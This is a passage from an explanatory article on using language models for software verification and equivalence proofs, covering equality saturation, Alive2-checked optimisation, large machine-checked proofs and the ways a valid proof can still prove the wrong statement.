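Claude Opus 5.5 correctly called these two programs equivalent, but its argument was faulty. It claimed that `x` has the same value in both whenever they reach point H, at the top of the loop. In one run that the researchers traced, `x` is 5 after the first pixel. When the programs return to H, the old one has already reset `x` to 0, but `x` is still 5 in the new one.

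A correct invariant needs three cases. Before the first pixel, `x` is 0 in both programs. Between pixels, `x` is 0 in the old program but can have any value in the new one, which is about to reset it. After the last pixel, `x` has the same value in both programs. When Claude had to write a formal proof that the same two programs are equivalent, its first attempt left the claim about the main loop unproved. Claude supplied the three cases after the checker required a proof of that claim. The checker would have rejected the relation Claude gave in its informal explanation.

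The models agreed with cvc5 on 98.8% of the individual claims taken from their own proofs, but they accepted 27 of the 411 claims that cvc5 had shown to be false. In 23 of GPT-6 Luna's first proofs, every unproved claim was true but a step connecting the claims was false.

### Choosing among rewrites known to be safe

A tool can limit a model to changes already known to preserve behaviour, instead of checking whatever the model writes. *Equality saturation* starts from one expression and a list of rules, such as a + b = b + a. It applies the rules wherever they fit and keeps the old forms along with the new ones. An *e-graph* stores this large collection compactly by sharing the parts that expressions have in common. The tool then picks the best expression it has found.

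The collection can become too large to search. Peng, Ji and Xiong (2025), in *Equality Saturation Guided by Large Language Models*, use a model to choose a direction. Their system, LGuess, applies the rules for a short time, has the model compare some of the resulting expressions, and starts again from the one that seems closest to the goal. In one example, it simplifies (x + y)² in a kind of arithmetic where anything added to itself gives 0:

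1. (x + y)²
2. (x + y) · (x + y)
3. (x · x + y · x) + (x · y + y · y)
4. (x · x + 0) + y · y
5. x² + y²

GPT-4o chose these stages, and every step between them came from the rules. A poor choice could waste time but could not produce an expression unequal to the original. When GPT-4o worked alone, it could produce the answer but not a valid chain of steps leading to it.

Peng and colleagues tested LGuess on 320 problems that required factoring a long polynomial. LGuess solved 255, equality saturation alone solved 204, and GPT-4o alone solved 3. On the 80 hardest problems, which had at least four factors and four variables, LGuess solved 30 and equality saturation solved 2.

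A newer model might do much better alone. The guarantee also requires rules that are correct for the arithmetic the program uses. Replacing `x * 2 / 2` with `x` is safe for unlimited integers but not for 8-bit ones. The system can make only the changes its rules allow, so it could not replace the loop in `dedupe` with a dictionary unless someone had already proved a rule for that change.

In *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization*, Singh, Feng and Saha (2026) let a model write the new code freely but kept it only if Alive2 accepted it. They trained a version of Code Llama to imitate Wyvern, an optimiser that delays calculating a function's argument until the function needs it. This saves time if the function rarely uses the argument but adds work if the function uses it often. When a check failed, the model received the error message and tried again. Nineteen programs needed retries,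 most only because of syntax errors, and all passed within nine attempts.

The researchers observed no change in behaviour on LLVM's test programs. But the model's versions took 97% longer on average than Wyvern's, and only 9.8% of them ran faster. A minority of slow programs accounts for much of this gap. The comparison is with Wyvern's output, so it doesn't mean that the model made the original programs slower. The model never delayed more calculations than Wyvern, and usually delayed fewer. An equivalence check doesn't penalize delaying fewer calculations, because an unchanged function always passes.

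Singh and colleagues overstate what Alive2 proves about code with long loops when they say the check covers all inputs. Code that delays a calculation also often uses a pointer to the function that will perform it. The 2021 version of Alive2 skipped code with such pointers, so the guarantee may cover less of the code than it seems to.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

Proving properties of whole programs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked on the project with Theorem, a company that specialises in formal verification.

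The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software with generated inputs. Each test has an *entry point*, a small program that passes the generated input to the library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes Claude's proofs that 239 of these programs exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

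According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, the proofs, written for the proof checker Rocq, total about 180 million lines. A compiled program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or roughly 33 per instruction. Rocq checks each step, so nobody has to read every line. While writing the proofs, Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

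These results show that models can write very large proofs about real software. But "never crashes" is a property of one program, so proving it doesn't show that an edit preserved behaviour. If a model changed a library so that it returned wrong answers without failing, the edited version could still satisfy the same theorem. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) makes the related point that logic bugs, which break a program's unwritten rules, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

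A new version that is equivalent to the old one keeps the old one's bugs. If the old version crashes on some input, the new version does too.

Proving that code meets a full specification of its results comes closer to proving equivalence. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, follows the format's published standard. Two versions that follow the same standard can still differ, because a standard can leave choices open. For example, they can compress the same file into different bytes that both unpack correctly, and a caller that compares compressed files would detect the change.

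### Does a proof settle the matter?

A valid proof can still prove the wrong statement. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), an essay from a company that sells verification services, describes a tool that had to translate into formal language the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45. The tool declared x to be a whole number, but no whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

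The same thing can happen in an equivalence proof. If a model writes a condition that no input meets, any two programs are equivalent under it. A condition that excludes only some inputs is harder to spot. The proof that the `dict.fromkeys` version of `dedupe` matches the original on lists of strings is correct, but it doesn't cover callers that pass nested lists.

A proof also concerns a model of the program, which may not match the code. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test that asked Claude to write a formal description of how Etcd, a database, keeps its copies in agreement. Claude returned essentially the description from the original paper on Raft, the method Etcd uses. It passed every check but did not closely reflect Etcd's code. Across leading language models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for syntax and about 46% for matching the code. Tolmach and Klaus recommend using a translator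 with fixed rules to produce the formal model from the code, or at least differential fuzzing of the model against the program.

Even the meaning of the language can be disputed. Lopes and colleagues found at least five possible meanings for one LLVM instruction when its input is undefined, and different parts of the compiler relied on different ones. Fixing the resulting bugs first required the developers to agree on a meaning.

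Software outside the proof can fail too. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified implementation of zlib. The fuzzer found a buffer overflow in the runtime of the Lean language, the supporting code that every Lean program depends on. According to an extract on jmason.ie (2026), 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the application's own code, and both of the bugs found were outside what the proofs covered. A user of the program would still have been exposed to the overflow.

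Researchers can extend these limits. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about a complete program running on Linux, including the standard library code built into it. The proof is about the machine code itself, so it doesn't rely on the compiler being correct, but it still needs an accurate description of the processor and Linux.

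Calls to code that isn't available to the checker require further assumptions. Alive2 lets an unknown function change memory in any way, but assumes that the function behaves identically whenever its arguments and the memory are the same. That assumption holds for a square-root function, but not for one that reads the clock or queries a remote database, unless the model of the program includes the time or the database's contents. Alive2 also rejects new calls in the edited code, so even a harmless extra log message would count as a failure. When LLVM replaces `printf` with the simpler `puts` to print fixed text, Alive2 needs built-in support for both functions to accept the change. In 2021 it had such support for 117 of the 463 library functions that LLVM treats specially.

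Most edits are supposed to change something, so the proof has to leave out the intended change. For the edit that makes `dedupe` accept `None`, the proof must show that the old and new versions agree on every other permitted input. A separate test can check the result for `None`. An edit that only adds a check for `None` meets this condition, but one that also switches to `list(set(xs))` does not.

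The exception here is a single value, which is easy to write down. For a request such as "make the search results more relevant", nobody can say in advance which results should stay the same, so there is no condition to prove.
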